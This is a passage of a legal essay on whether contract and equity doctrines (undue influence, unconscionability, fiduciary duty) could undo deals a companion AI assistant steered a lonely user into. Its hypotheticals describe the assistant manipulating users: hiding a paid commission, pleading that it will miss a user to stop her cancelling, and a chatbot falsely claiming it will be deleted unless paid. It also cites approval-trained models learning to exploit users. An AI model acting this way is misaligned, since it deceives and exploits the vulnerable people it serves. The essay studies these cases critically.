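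The best answer comes from *Allcard v. Skinner*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1887. Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1871, took a vow of poverty and gave the sisterhood everything she had. The Spectator reported at the time of the trial that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer. Lindley, one of the judges, found no sign that the head of the sisterhood had pressed her to give, and attributed the gifts to her own devotion and willing obedience. He still held that she could have reclaimed them when she left, because while she belonged to the sisterhood she couldn't resist the pressure of its vows and rules. She lost because she waited about six years after leaving to sue.

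Another of the judges, Lord Justice Cotton, said that courts intervene in these cases as a matter of public policy, to prevent abuse of such relationships, whether or not the recipient did anything wrong. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* summarises a later case in which the recipient of a gift stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing. She lost for the same reason. If a sincere nun and a kind neighbour can exert undue influence without meaning to, a provider can't avoid a finding of undue influence merely because its software has no intentions.

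But judges have also described undue influence in terms that suggest blame. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls wrote that influence is undue when someone has misused it. Bigwood (2026), in *Rescuing 'Fiduciary' Undue Influence Law in Australia?*, sees two theories here. The first treats the presumption as a way to prove that somebody probably abused their influence. The second treats it as a preventive rule, which applies because the relationship creates a risk of abuse, even if none occurred. Bigwood traces the preventive rule to *Allcard* but believes that the judges in *Thorne* adopted the first theory for Australia.

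The choice would affect how Ruth's provider defended itself. If the presumption is only a tool of proof, the provider could produce its logs and design records and argue that nothing improper happened. Under the preventive rule, it would have to show that Ruth gave free and informed consent, and evidence of careful engineering would not help it. The preventive rule suits assistants better because a model trained on users' approval can learn to exploit some of them without anyone at the company intending it, as an experiment by Williams and colleagues showed.

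Even if a court did require intent, it might not have to ask whether the assistant has a mind. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law has never used intent to mean only what someone was thinking. Courts routinely infer it from conduct or attribute one party's intent to another. If a provider chose to take commissions and let its assistant recommend the products that earned them, a court can examine that human decision.

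Ruth might also trust the character she talks to without thinking about the company behind it. That shouldn't help the provider much, since it controls the character and collects the money. In *Allcard*, too, the trust was placed in a person, while the property went to support an institution's work.

Users may not notice some manipulation. Faraoni's thesis, *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology* (2024), describes systems that find connections in personal data that humans can't see, and use them to steer people into contracts without their awareness. In *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (2026), Faraoni notes that the EU's ban on manipulative AI doesn't apply in the United Kingdom, and asks whether a contract that someone signs because of such manipulation is valid.

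The signs in *Odorizzi* would often be missing in these cases, because a hidden technique doesn't need haste or threats. The presumption is more useful, since Lindley thought it existed partly to protect people whose circumstances make influence impossible to prove. But it depends on an existing relationship. If a shopping assistant manipulated Ruth in a five-minute chat the first time she used it, she would probably need a different legal ground.

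### Does it matter that the provider charges a fee?

A provider could object that Ruth is its customer and that it was never her confidant. She pays a subscription to a company she knows is a business, and businesses are allowed to want her money. Lord Nicholls's remark about reasonable fees supports this. So does a passage in *Odorizzi*, where the court found no relationship of trust between the teacher and the school officials, partly because people negotiating the end of a relationship expect to look after their own interests. A customer trying to cancel is in much the same position.

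This objection defeats most of Ruth's complaint about the renewal. She bought more of a service she already used, at its normal price, and a single plea is far less pressure than Odorizzi faced.

However, a fee doesn't rule out a relationship of trust. Solicitors and doctors charge for their work, yet the law automatically assumes they have influence over their clients and patients. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that AI systems, which companies now market as advisers, therapists and companions, cultivate a kind of trust that older digital platforms lacked.

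Ruth's subscription was an agreement to pay for conversation, so it doesn't explain why she would put $30,000 into a product whose seller was paying the provider a $600 commission. If the assistant never mentioned the commission, the provider would struggle to show that her decision was informed.

Ruth would face one more obstacle, because she bought the product from the seller but the influence came from the provider. Someone who receives a gift through another person's undue influence may have to return it even if they didn't know about the influence. In *Wu v Wu*, the Australian case Bigwood discusses, a daughter had to give up half of a house because her mother had unduly influenced her father to transfer it. A seller who has given something in return is better protected, and Ruth would probably have to show that the seller knew or should have known about the influence. This seller at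 least knew it was paying for the recommendation.

### Time, personal data and the sister

A court can only undo an act that changed someone's legal position. The act need not involve a payment, since Odorizzi was trying to undo a resignation. Ruth's evenings with the assistant don't qualify because they transferred no right that a court could give back, even though her time matters to her and her attention may be worth money to a provider that sells advertising. She could challenge only an agreement she made along the way, such as the subscription.

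Personal data is a closer case. If the assistant persuades Ruth to let the provider use her conversations for advertising, she has granted a permission with commercial value, and a court could reasonably treat that as a transaction. The court could cancel the permission and stop further use of the data, even if it couldn't reverse what the provider had already done.

Confiding in the assistant at night is different, because the user reveals something without agreeing to anything. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* describes how chatbots "solicit self-disclosure and perform care". Privacy law and the law of confidence deal with such disclosures more directly than undue influence does.

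The incident with the sister involves no transaction, so a court would have nothing to undo. California's phrase "refrain from acting" could describe someone who stops phoning a relative, but the section's examples for judging the fairness of the result are mostly about money and property.

If Ruth went on to cut her sister out of her will, a court would have a document to examine and could ask how she came to want the change. If the rift came before the investment, it could also strengthen Ruth's claim over the investment, because without it her sister might well have asked who was being paid.

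## When is it unconscionable to profit from another's weakness?

Ruth has no relationship of trust with a shopping assistant she has never used before, so she couldn't rely on the presumption of undue influence. But if the assistant sold her an expensive product while she was plainly distraught, she might still be able to undo the sale as an unconscionable dealing. A dealing is unconscionable when one party knows of the other's weakness and takes unfair advantage of it.

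In an undue influence case, judges ask whether the weaker party's decision was really her own. In a case of unconscionable dealing, they look mainly at how the stronger party acted once it knew of the weakness, and they can undo a deal even if the weaker party entered it voluntarily. A claimant can make both claims, but neither helps with Ruth's sister, because there is still no transaction to undo.

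### A guarantee signed in a kitchen

The leading case, *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (described by Australian Contract Law), reached the High Court of Australia in 1983. Mr and Mrs Amadio, aged 76 and 71, had moved from Italy more than 40 years earlier and had a limited grasp of written English. Their son Vincenzo ran a building company that seemed to be flourishing, and he once threw a Christmas party for two or three thousand people. But the company couldn't pay its debts, and his bank had helped to hide this by paying the company's cheques to suppliers of building materials while bouncing others.

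The bank agreed to lend more to their son's company if Mr and Mrs Amadio guaranteed its debts with a property they owned. In March 1977 its branch manager, Mr Virgo, brought the document to their kitchen while Mr Amadio was reading the newspaper and Mrs Amadio was washing the dishes. They signed it without reading it. Their son had told them that they would owe at most about $50,000 and that the guarantee would last six months. Virgo corrected Mr Amadio about the six months but said nothing about the amount, which was unlimited. The company soon collapsed, and the bank demanded almost $240,000.

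Three of the five judges set the guarantee aside as unconscionable. A fourth reached the same result because the bank had failed to disclose its unusual arrangements with the son, and the fifth would have enforced the guarantee.

The Amadios first had to show a special disadvantage, which Justice Mason defined as a condition that seriously affects someone's ability to judge their own best interests. Examples include illness, drunkenness, poverty and a lack of needed advice, but the judges refused to draw up a complete list. An ordinary difference in bargaining power doesn't count. In the later case of *ACCC v Berbatis* (2003), shopping-centre tenants had to drop a legal claim against their landlord to get a new lease. The High Court of Australia found no special disadvantage because the tenants, though in a weak position, could still judge their own interests.

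The Amadios also had to show that the bank was sufficiently aware of their disadvantage. Virgo knew their age, their limited English and the state of the company, and he had no reason to think that anyone but Vincenzo had advised them. Mason thought it was enough that these facts would have made any reasonable person wonder whether the couple could judge the deal for themselves.

The unfair advantage lay in going ahead anyway, though nobody accused Virgo of dishonesty. He had assumed that Vincenzo had explained everything, even though he knew Vincenzo had never read the document. Justice Wilson thought Virgo could have met his obligation by making sure the couple understood the guarantee, or by recommending independent advice and giving them time to get it.

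The bank then had a chance to show that the transaction was "fair, just and reasonable", but it didn't seriously try. Justice Deane suggested that the bank might have had a good argument if the guarantee had stopped at $50,000 and the couple had known how badly the company was doing.

Ruth's investment also involves three parties. The Amadios depended on their son, but the bank benefited, and it lost because it knew they were relying on someone with his own reasons for wanting them to sign. The seller of Ruth's investment likewise knows that her adviser isn't neutral, but it may know nothing about her state of mind. The provider's system holds that information, but the provider isn't a party to the sale. Ruth would have to persuade a judge either to attribute the provider's knowledge to the seller, as the High Court attributed Virgo's knowledge to the bank, or to treat the $600 commission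 as the provider's own gain from the deal.

### A house bought for love

Loneliness is harder to prove than age or poor English. The High Court's 1992 decision in *Louth v Diprose* is the most useful precedent because the disadvantage in that case was emotional dependence.

Australian Contract Law's *Louth v Diprose* reproduces much of the judges' reasoning. Louis Diprose, a solicitor, fell in love with Carol Louth after they met in Tasmania in 1981. She refused to marry him and moved to Adelaide, where he followed her. He wrote her a volume of love poems, gave her jewellery and a washing machine, and paid household bills he found lying around. She told him she didn't feel the same way but was happy to be friends.

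Louth was paying a low rent for a house that belonged to her sister's husband. After that marriage broke up, he told her she couldn't assume she would live there forever, and that perhaps she should pay more rent or put her name on a housing list. She told Diprose that the house would have to be sold and that she would kill herself if she had to leave. In 1985 Diprose bought the house for $58,000 and, because she insisted, put it in her name. Three years later they quarrelled, and he asked for it back.

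The trial judge found that Louth had "manufactured an atmosphere of crisis", and six of the seven High Court judges upheld his decision in favour of Diprose. Justice Deane based the special disadvantage on both Diprose's infatuation and his extreme vulnerability once he believed that the woman he loved faced eviction and might kill herself. Louth knew about this vulnerability and had largely created it. Justice Brennan added that the relationship was different in kind from an ordinary courtship.

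Diprose understood property law far better than Louth did, and she was the one with money troubles. A generally competent person can therefore still be at a special disadvantage in one relationship. Ruth might easily do her own tax return and compare electricity tariffs, yet be unable to judge a proposal from the assistant she talks to every night.

Justice Toohey dissented. He pointed out that Louth had never pretended to love Diprose, and that buying the house was Diprose's idea, which he had taken plenty of time over. As a solicitor, Diprose must have known what putting the house in her name meant. Toohey also thought the evidence didn't support the finding that Louth had manufactured a crisis. In his view, Diprose was emotionally involved with Louth but not emotionally dependent on her in any sense that mattered legally.

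His criticism has some force because the outcome depended heavily on one judge's impression of two witnesses. The trial judge had found Louth "calculating", and three of the six judges in the majority mostly explained why they should not disturb such findings. The legal scholar Lisa Sarmas later argued, in *Storytelling and the Law* (1994), that the judges had relied on stereotypes about a manipulative woman and a lovesick man, and had given too little weight to Louth's own vulnerability. A court hearing a claim about an assistant would at least have the conversation logs, so less would depend on how the user came across as a witness.

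Suppose a companion chatbot told a devoted user that it would be deleted unless she paid, when the provider had no such plan. A court that followed the majority might well treat this as a manufactured crisis and undo the payment. But if the assistant had regularly reminded the user that it was software and couldn't love her, the provider could argue, as Toohey did, that she fully understood her situation. That defence is weaker in Ruth's case because her assistant told her it would miss her. Still, one affectionate sentence puts far less pressure on a person than a threat of suicide.

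The High Court of Australia later went further in *Bridgewater v Leahy* (1998), where nobody had manufactured a crisis. An elderly farmer sold land to his nephew and then released him from most of the debt. A majority held that the uncle's emotional dependence put him at a special disadvantage, and set aside the release. If courts followed that approach, a provider could lose a benefit it had merely accepted from a dependent user.

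### Canada does not require knowledge

Canadian courts apply a two-part test for unconscionability, and neither part concerns what the stronger party knew. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020). David Heller, who delivered food for Uber in Ontario, wanted to sue the company, but its standard contract required arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting arbitration would have cost him US$14,500, most of what he earned in a year.

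Seven of the nine judges held that the arbitration clause was unconscionable. They asked whether the parties had unequal bargaining power, meaning that one couldn't adequately protect their interests, and whether the bargain was improvident. As Girgis (2020) explains, a bargain is improvident if it unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly disadvantages the weaker one. It needn't be grossly unfair. Judges assess it in context and at the time of the contract, so a deal doesn't become improvident just because it later turns out badly.

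The other two judges disagreed with this approach. Justice Brown thought the clause was invalid because it denied Heller access to justice, and he criticised the majority for dropping the requirement of knowledge. Justice Côté would have respected the agreement to arbitrate, subject to conditions.

Under the Canadian test, someone like Ruth could avoid a long argument about what software can know. She would have to show that she couldn't protect her interests and that the deal was a bad one, but not that anyone had read her saved notes. *Heller* is a limited guide to closer cases, though. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021), called the result predictable given the steep cost of arbitration, and few assistants impose terms that harsh.

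### Procedure and substance in the United States

American courts usually divide unconscionability into two parts. Procedural unconscionability concerns how the parties made the contract, including pressure, hidden terms and the lack of a real choice. Substantive unconscionability concerns the terms themselves, such as an extreme price or a one-sided penalty. Courts generally want some evidence of both.

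The classic case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965). A woman in Washington bought household goods on instalments from one shop over five years. An obscure clause gave the shop the right to repossess every item until she had paid for all of them, so when she fell behind on an approximately $515 stereo, it tried to take everything back. The shop had sold her the stereo knowing that she was supporting seven children on $218 a month from the government. The appeals court told the trial court to consider whether she had lacked a meaningful choice and whether the terms unreasonably favoured the shop.

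Many courts weigh the two parts on a sliding scale, so very harsh terms can make up for thin evidence of pressure, and vice versa. Cheong and Zou (2025), in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, suggest that this approach could help when opaque software makes or shapes a contract. They discuss a dispute that the law of mistake couldn't resolve, in which algorithmic errors led to cryptocurrency trades at 250 times the market price. In such a case, the terms can be strong evidence even when nobody can reconstruct how the system arrived at them.

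A sliding scale helps less when the terms look normal. An assistant could track Ruth's moods for months, wait for an evening when she was most vulnerable, and sell her an ordinary subscription at the advertised price. She would have a good deal of evidence that the sale was procedurally unfair, but almost none that its terms were.

### Should carelessness be enough?

In Australia, the main dispute is over how blameworthy the stronger party must be. Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson (2025), in *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On*, argue that the High Court has narrowed the doctrine without justifying the change. The judges in *Amadio* objected to "unconscientious" advantage-taking, but later judges spoke of exploitation and victimisation. In *Kakavas* (2013), a case between a gambler and a casino, the court held that indifference to the other party's interests wasn't enough.

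Exploitation has to be deliberate, or at least reckless. Bigwood and colleagues think this standard doesn't fit *Amadio* itself, since nothing suggested that the bank had set out to prey on an elderly couple. At worst, the bank took the couple's guarantee without the simple precautions the situation called for. Bigwood and colleagues call this "transactional neglect" and would let courts undo a deal because of it, even if the stronger party had no wish to exploit anyone. The stronger party would still need to have had enough information to show that the other person was, or might well be, at a special disadvantage, and to have carelessly failed to respond.

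Their main reason is that a vulnerable person who signs a deal they can't judge loses the same money whether the other side was predatory or merely careless. The precautions are usually easy to take, and the court would only be undoing a transaction. They also think the requirement of a special disadvantage is strict enough to keep out weak claims.

The obligation they describe is modest. Ruth couldn't sue a provider merely for failing to take precautions, because equity treats precautions as a condition of keeping the benefit of a deal, not a duty the weaker party can enforce. A provider that sold her nothing would have no such benefit to lose.

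Supporters of the narrower rule can reply that undoing a contract also hurts the other side. A seller that charged a normal price and meant no harm has relied on the deal, and adults can't make binding agreements if they can escape every one they regret. In *Heller*, Justice Brown similarly wanted something to connect the stronger party with the weaker party's plight before making the stronger party bear the consequences. Proof of exploitation provides that connection and limits how far judges can rewrite bargains, as Bigwood and colleagues accept. But they reply that carelessness is also a fault, so the stronger party would still answer for its own conduct.

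A carelessness standard could also lead companies to turn away people who seem vulnerable. A bank might stop accepting guarantees from pensioners, for example, including those who can decide perfectly well.

The argument that precautions take little effort also applies better to a bank manager than to a software provider. Virgo had two people in front of him and needed to ask one question. A provider would have to pick out the users who need help from millions of conversations, and the depression classifier that Sehgal and colleagues tested was not accurate enough to do that.

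But a provider can be careful about large purchases without a classifier. Before any user put $30,000 into a product, the assistant could disclose the commission, ask what share of their savings was at stake, and suggest waiting a day. These steps would cost little compared with the sum involved, so it seems reasonable to hold a provider responsible for carelessly omitting them.

### Ruth's two purchases

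The choice of test matters much more for the investment than for the renewal. The table assumes that $30,000 is nearly all of Ruth's savings and that the product has a fair market price but locks up her money for ten years. For simplicity, it also assumes that the provider sold the product itself and that nobody there read the note about her loneliness or set out to target lonely users.

| Test | $240 plan | $30,000 investment |
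|---|---|---|
| Australia's narrower rule | Probably fails, because Ruth can still judge whether the service is worth $20 a month | Probably fails, because nobody deliberately exploited her |
| Transactional neglect | Probably fails for the same reason | Probably succeeds if the note and the size of the purchase should have prompted some precautions |
| Canada | Probably fails, because the bargain isn't improvident | Probably succeeds, whatever the provider knew |
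| United States | Probably fails, because the terms are ordinary | Uncertain; depends on how harsh the ten-year lock is and how clearly the assistant explained it |

The answer under the narrower rule could change if Ruth found an internal message about selling to lonely customers, because it would be evidence of deliberate exploitation. She wouldn't need that evidence in Canada.

She would have more trouble if the provider could show that the investment suited her, for example because it was a small part of her savings and she could sell it at any time. That bargain wouldn't be improvident under Canadian law, and an Australian court would probably accept that it was fair even if she had been lonely when she made it.

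### What a fair price proves

A fair price is most damaging to a claim where the claimant must prove a bad bargain. Canadian courts require this, and English courts seem to as well, so a provider that charged Ruth its normal price for the annual plan would have a strong defence there. In Australia, an unfair price is only evidence that the buyer was at a disadvantage and that the seller made use of it, and a claimant can try to prove both in other ways. New Zealand's position is similar. Courts there usually find a marked gap between the value of what each side gave, but can set a bargain aside without one (Chan, 2022, *Future-Proof Doctrine or Relic of an Equitable Past?*).

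Ruth could therefore, in theory, challenge a fairly priced renewal in Australia or New Zealand. But she would lack her best evidence, an unfair price, and the provider could use the fair price to show that the deal was fair. She would have to argue that one sentence about missing her had seriously impaired her judgment.

In *Amadio*, Justice Deane gave one reason why a deal may be unconscionable even when the price is adequate. The bank let the son's company borrow more in return for his parents' guarantee, so the parents took on the risk while the company got the benefit.

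A deal can also be fairly priced and still be wrong for the person who makes it. A widow who sells her house at full market value the week after her husband's funeral has still lost a home she had always meant to stay in. Ruth's locked-up investment could harm her in a similar way. The product might be worth $30,000 to an investor who can wait ten years, but be a bad choice for a woman of 61 who may need the money for a new roof next winter. Canadian judges could consider this because they assess improvidence in context, and an Australian judge could consider it when deciding whether the transaction was fair.

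None of these tests works well for the $600 commission on a suitable investment. If Ruth got a sensible product at a fair price, she would struggle to show that anyone took unfair advantage of her. She might still feel betrayed on learning that the assistant was paid to recommend it, but that is a complaint about disloyalty, and parties to an ordinary bargain don't owe each other loyalty.

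## Can a provider become a user's fiduciary?

A fiduciary is someone who must by law act loyally for another person in matters entrusted to them. If Ruth's provider was her fiduciary when its assistant recommended the investment, taking the secret $600 commission would be a legal wrong even if the product suited her and the price was fair. Canadian courts could probably find such a duty without going far beyond existing case law, as long as the assistant had presented itself as advising Ruth in her own interest. They would have much more trouble finding one that covered the rift with her sister.

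### Fiduciaries by status and by fact

Trustees, executors, lawyers, company directors and guardians are fiduciaries because of their position, and they owe loyalty from the moment they take it up. Other people become fiduciaries because of how they deal with a particular person. A stockbroker who only carries out orders usually isn't a fiduciary, but one whose client relies on his advice may be.

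A provider holds none of the positions that traditionally make someone a fiduciary, so Ruth would have to show from the facts that it had become hers. She could use much of the evidence of trust that she would need for the presumption of undue influence, but the consequences for the provider would be stricter. A provider facing that presumption can defend the transaction by showing that she decided freely. A fiduciary generally can't keep a secret profit even if she decided freely, because it needed her informed consent to the profit itself.

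### Is vulnerability enough?

In *Frame v Smith* (1987), a father sued his former wife and her new husband for cutting him off from his children. Most of the judges in Canada's highest court rejected his claim. Justice Wilson dissented and would have let him sue for breach of fiduciary duty. She thought that fiduciary relationships tend to share three features, which the court quoted in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Elder Advocates of Alberta Society* (2011):

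- One party has scope to exercise some discretion or power.
- That party can use it unilaterally to affect the other's legal or practical interests.
- The other party is peculiarly vulnerable to, or at the mercy of, whoever holds the power.

Ruth's provider fits this description well, since it controls the assistant she depends on for company. But many employers fit it too, and an employer isn't ordinarily its workers' fiduciary.

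The Supreme Court of Canada case *Norberg v. Wynrib* (1992) concerned a doctor, Morris Wynrib, who found out that his patient Laura Norberg was addicted to painkillers and gave her drugs in return for sex. All six judges held him liable, but for three different reasons. Three judges called it battery, because the imbalance of power meant that her apparent consent had no legal effect. Justice Sopinka thought she had consented, but found that Wynrib had failed in his professional duty to treat her addiction. Justices McLachlin and L'Heureux-Dubé held that he had breached a fiduciary duty.

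McLachlin wrote that fiduciary duties can protect vital personal interests as well as legal and financial ones. She also thought a fiduciary can't easily defend himself by blaming the victim for going along with the abuse. Both points would help Ruth, but only two of the six judges adopted this reasoning, and the case involved a doctor, who already owed his patient loyalty.

The closest case to Ruth's investment is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Hodgkinson v. Simms* (1994). Robert Hodgkinson, a stockbroker who knew little about tax planning, hired an accountant, David Simms, for independent advice. Simms encouraged him to rely on that advice, and Hodgkinson rarely questioned it. He bought four real estate investments that Simms recommended, without knowing that Simms was also working for the developers. He paid a fair price, but the property market fell and he lost heavily.

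Four of the seven judges held that Simms was a fiduciary and had to compensate Hodgkinson for his losses. Hodgkinson had made the final decision each time, but the majority thought the advice was in substance an exercise of power over him, because people tend to follow an independent adviser without suspicion. They asked whether Hodgkinson could reasonably have expected Simms to act in his best interests on this subject. Outside the established categories of fiduciary relationship, they also wanted evidence of a mutual understanding that the adviser had given up his own self-interest.

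The three dissenting judges would have required the client to rely totally on the adviser. They reasoned that a client who keeps the power to decide for himself can sue an adviser for breach of contract or carelessness, but shouldn't be able to demand the loyalty of a trustee. Their rule would be easier to apply, but it would exclude most people who take advice, including Ruth, who made her own decision to buy the product.

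### The undertaking requirement

The Supreme Court of Canada later set a firmer limit in *Perez v. Galambos et al* (2009). Estela Perez managed the office of a small law firm, which had also acted as her lawyer on two wills and two mortgages. She lent the firm $200,000 without security, and when it collapsed she recovered nothing. An appeal court found that the firm's owner had power over her and that she depended on him. It held that this made him a fiduciary, even without any mutual understanding that he would act only in her interests.

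The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a relationship of power and dependency isn't automatically fiduciary. The alleged fiduciary must have undertaken, expressly or by implication, to act loyally for the other person. Perez had offered the loans on her own initiative and kept control of the decision to lend, and the owner had never undertaken to put her interests first in those loans. The firm's work on her wills and mortgages didn't extend its duty to the loans. Dickson, who was one of the firm's lawyers in the case, concludes in *Case Summary Galambos v Perez, 2009 SCC 48* that a fiduciary relationship requires both an undertaking by the fiduciary and a transfer of discretionary power by the other person.

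In the *Elder Advocates* case, about 12,500 residents of long-term care homes sued the government of Alberta. More than half were 85 or older, and none could live alone. They alleged that the province had inflated their housing and meal charges to subsidise medical care it should have paid for itself. The Supreme Court of Canada assumed this was true but still struck out the fiduciary claim, though it let other claims continue. The residents were vulnerable because of age and illness, not because of their relationship with the province, and the province had never undertaken to put their interests ahead of those of everyone else who relied on public money.

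Someone in Ruth's position must therefore show that the provider undertook to act in her best interests, that she was vulnerable to its control, and that it could harm her legal or substantial practical interests. Vulnerability counts for more when it comes from the relationship. Ruth's grief predates the assistant, so her dependence after four months of nightly talk is more useful evidence.

Whether the provider gave Ruth an undertaking would probably decide her claim over the investment. By analogy with Perez's wills and mortgages, comforting her at night doesn't make the provider responsible for her savings. But if the assistant told her that it had compared several products on her behalf and picked the best one for her, a judge could reasonably treat that as an undertaking to advise her loyally about this purchase. A judge would find it much harder to infer an undertaking if Ruth had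 asked for a list of products and the assistant had given her one with the sponsored entries clearly marked.

The provider would also argue that Ruth, like Perez, kept control of her money. Ruth could reply that Hodgkinson did too, and that he won because he followed advice he had good reason to trust. Her assistant steered her towards the product, whereas nobody at the law firm had asked Perez for a loan. If Ruth had instead connected her brokerage account and let the assistant decide what to buy and sell, the provider would look much more like an agent, one of the traditional fiduciary roles.

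### Australia forbids disloyalty but doesn't require care

Australian courts define fiduciary duties more narrowly. They mostly prohibit a fiduciary from profiting from its position without consent or letting its own interests conflict with its duty. They don't require it to take positive steps for the other person's benefit. In *Breen v Williams* (1996), the High Court of Australia rejected a patient's claim that her doctor's fiduciary duty entitled her to see her medical records. Canada's highest court had reached the opposite result four years earlier.

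An Australian court that found a fiduciary relationship could still deal with Ruth's $600, because a secret commission is a standard example of an unauthorised profit. The court would give her little help with her sister, because her main complaint there is that the assistant should have been more careful, and she would have to bring that claim in negligence.

### Information fiduciaries

Legal scholars were applying these ideas to technology companies long before people confided in chatbots. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, in a post for TeachPrivacy, traces the idea to a 2001 article by Ian Kerr, who thought some online services already had all the elements of a fiduciary relationship with their users. Solove made a similar argument about personal data in 2004. Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, made the best-known version of the argument in 2016, calling such companies "information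 fiduciaries".

Balkin compared the companies with doctors and lawyers, who learn sensitive things about their clients and may not use that knowledge against them. He also argued that this relationship would let the government regulate the companies somewhat more than the First Amendment allows for other speakers. That could matter to someone like Ruth if American courts decide that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, a question the judge in *Garcia* left open. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of internet law at Harvard, then proposed a bargain in which companies that accepted these duties would gain protection from differing state laws.

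Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that a company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If a social network makes more money when users scroll instead of sleeping, its directors can't be fully loyal to both users and shareholders. Khan and Pozen also worried that a comforting legal label would replace stronger measures, such as restricting targeted advertising or breaking up dominant companies.

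Balkin replied that directors must obey the law while they pursue profits, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders. This seems right as a matter of law. A hospital company's directors can't order its surgeons to perform needless operations to make money. The practical conflict is harder to resolve, because a company will look for ways around a duty that threatens most of its revenue. Ruth's provider is in a better position than a social network because it could stop taking commissions and still sell subscriptions.

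### When the assistant itself invites trust

Marks instead thinks the proposal failed because digital platforms have no defined purpose, users don't meaningfully delegate anything to them, and users' trust doesn't make them vulnerable in the way fiduciary law requires. But someone who asks an assistant what to do with her savings has asked it to do something on her behalf, unlike someone scrolling through holiday photos on a platform.

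Marks argues that an assistant can create a fiduciary duty through what it says and how it presents itself, and that the duty falls on the company that offered it to the user. A court would look at how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system described itself in conversation, and how the user relied on it. Cases would range from systems sold for a traditional fiduciary role to systems that never claimed the authority their users saw in them. The company would owe only the duties that match what its system undertook to do, not all the duties of a doctor or lawyer.

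This could supply the undertaking that *Galambos* requires. A provider might object that no employee promised Ruth anything, and that a language model can produce sentences its maker never approved. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a similar argument in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after his trip, and Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The customer's claim was for careless misinformation, which is easier to prove than a duty of loyalty, but companies can't rely on being able to disown what their chatbots write.

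A more serious difficulty is that warm language is often too vague to be an undertaking. "I'm here for you" might mean only that the assistant is available at two in the morning, so it doesn't obviously commit the provider to putting Ruth's interests ahead of its own on a particular matter. Marks's approach works best where the assistant has taken on a task, as it did with the investment.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, finds the undertaking in the product's design as a whole. Lange, a philosopher in Munich, argues that a company builds an assistant to seem attentive, constant and concerned for the user, and so invites the user to rely on the company's continuing good judgment. The undertaking is stronger if the product is for companionship or sensitive advice, if it encourages users to disclose a lot, and if the company designed it for long-term use. Once the undertaking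 is strong enough, the provider owes four duties:

- **Loyalty.** It may not put its own interests, or those of a third party, ahead of the user's.
- **Care.** It must make competent and informed decisions, which includes finding out what it needs to know.
- **Good faith.** It must use its control over the assistant for purposes that fit the relationship the user entered.
- **Candour.** It must tell users the facts they need to protect themselves, including later changes to the product.

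Lange thinks that a general assistant someone has used for months, customised and trusted with personal information would ordinarily qualify. That would cover very many people, many of whom use an assistant mainly for spreadsheets and recipes. His view also goes well beyond the Canadian cases, where the undertaking has to concern the specific interest at stake. But he is proposing standards for how companies organise themselves, such as independent reviews and separate teams, and leaves individual legal remedies aside. A company could sensibly adopt his standards even if no court would enforce them.

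Lange's duty of good faith limits what a provider may do to protect vulnerable users. He imagines a company that makes its assistant challenge users more often because it believes this is good for them. The company announces the change in advance and expects to lose business. Lange still considers this a breach if users never authorised the company to decide how they should live. By the same reasoning, a provider that judged Ruth too attached and made her assistant colder could wrong her, even if it meant well. The OpenAI and MIT trial suggests that the change might not help her either. Lange makes an exception for changes that the law requires, so a statute could give providers this authority even if users hadn't.

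In *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), Erickson turns fiduciary duty into rules for designers. An assistant with a conflict of interest should disclose it, remove it or decline to answer. If payday lenders fund a platform, for example, its assistant should disclose this to a user who asks about small-business loans, perhaps at the top of the reply. A conflict exists if a reasonable person would think the provider's finances, ownership or politics had compromised the assistant. The assistant should also keep private information from being used against the user and put the user's interests ahead of engagement.

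Erickson places the duty of loyalty on the company, in answer to the objection that a tool can't be loyal. He also argues that the idea is workable, because law firms and medical offices already manage it. The comparison is a little generous, since a law firm can check a new client for conflicts against a list of old ones, while an assistant may discuss thousands of companies' products in an hour. Commissions are easier to handle. The provider has to record them to get paid, so its software could automatically add a notice whenever the assistant recommends a product that earns one.

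Telling Ruth about the $600 might not be enough. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Software may not react to disclosure as those advisers did, but Ruth could easily discount its advice too little, as their clients did, and she might even trust it more for being open. Forkast reported in August 2026 that *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argued that disclosure doesn't stop AI agents from steering users towards their developers' interests, and that developers and deployers should owe fiduciary duties.

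### Whose money paid for the advice?

On these accounts, the provider would have to answer for the commission if it owed Ruth loyalty about the purchase. Marks would bar kickbacks outright. For Lange, the wrong lies in the provider's conflicted judgment, so it doesn't matter that the investment did well. In his example, a trustee who puts trust money into a business she personally profits from breaches her duty even if the business succeeds.

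The fiduciary approach might also give Ruth a claim against the seller. Solove notes in his TeachPrivacy post that American law can hold an outsider liable for knowingly helping a fiduciary breach a duty. The seller knew it was paying for the recommendation, but Ruth would still have to show that it knew enough about her relationship with the provider to recognise the payment as disloyal. A seller that deals with hundreds of websites might plausibly deny that.

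The renewal is a weaker case. Anyone who pays for a subscription knows that the company would like her to keep paying, so it is hard to find that the company has undertaken to ignore that interest. Marks would still bar a fiduciary provider from exploiting emotional reliance, and an assistant comes close to this when it tells a lonely customer who is trying to cancel that it will miss her.

### Is a relationship with a sister a protected interest?

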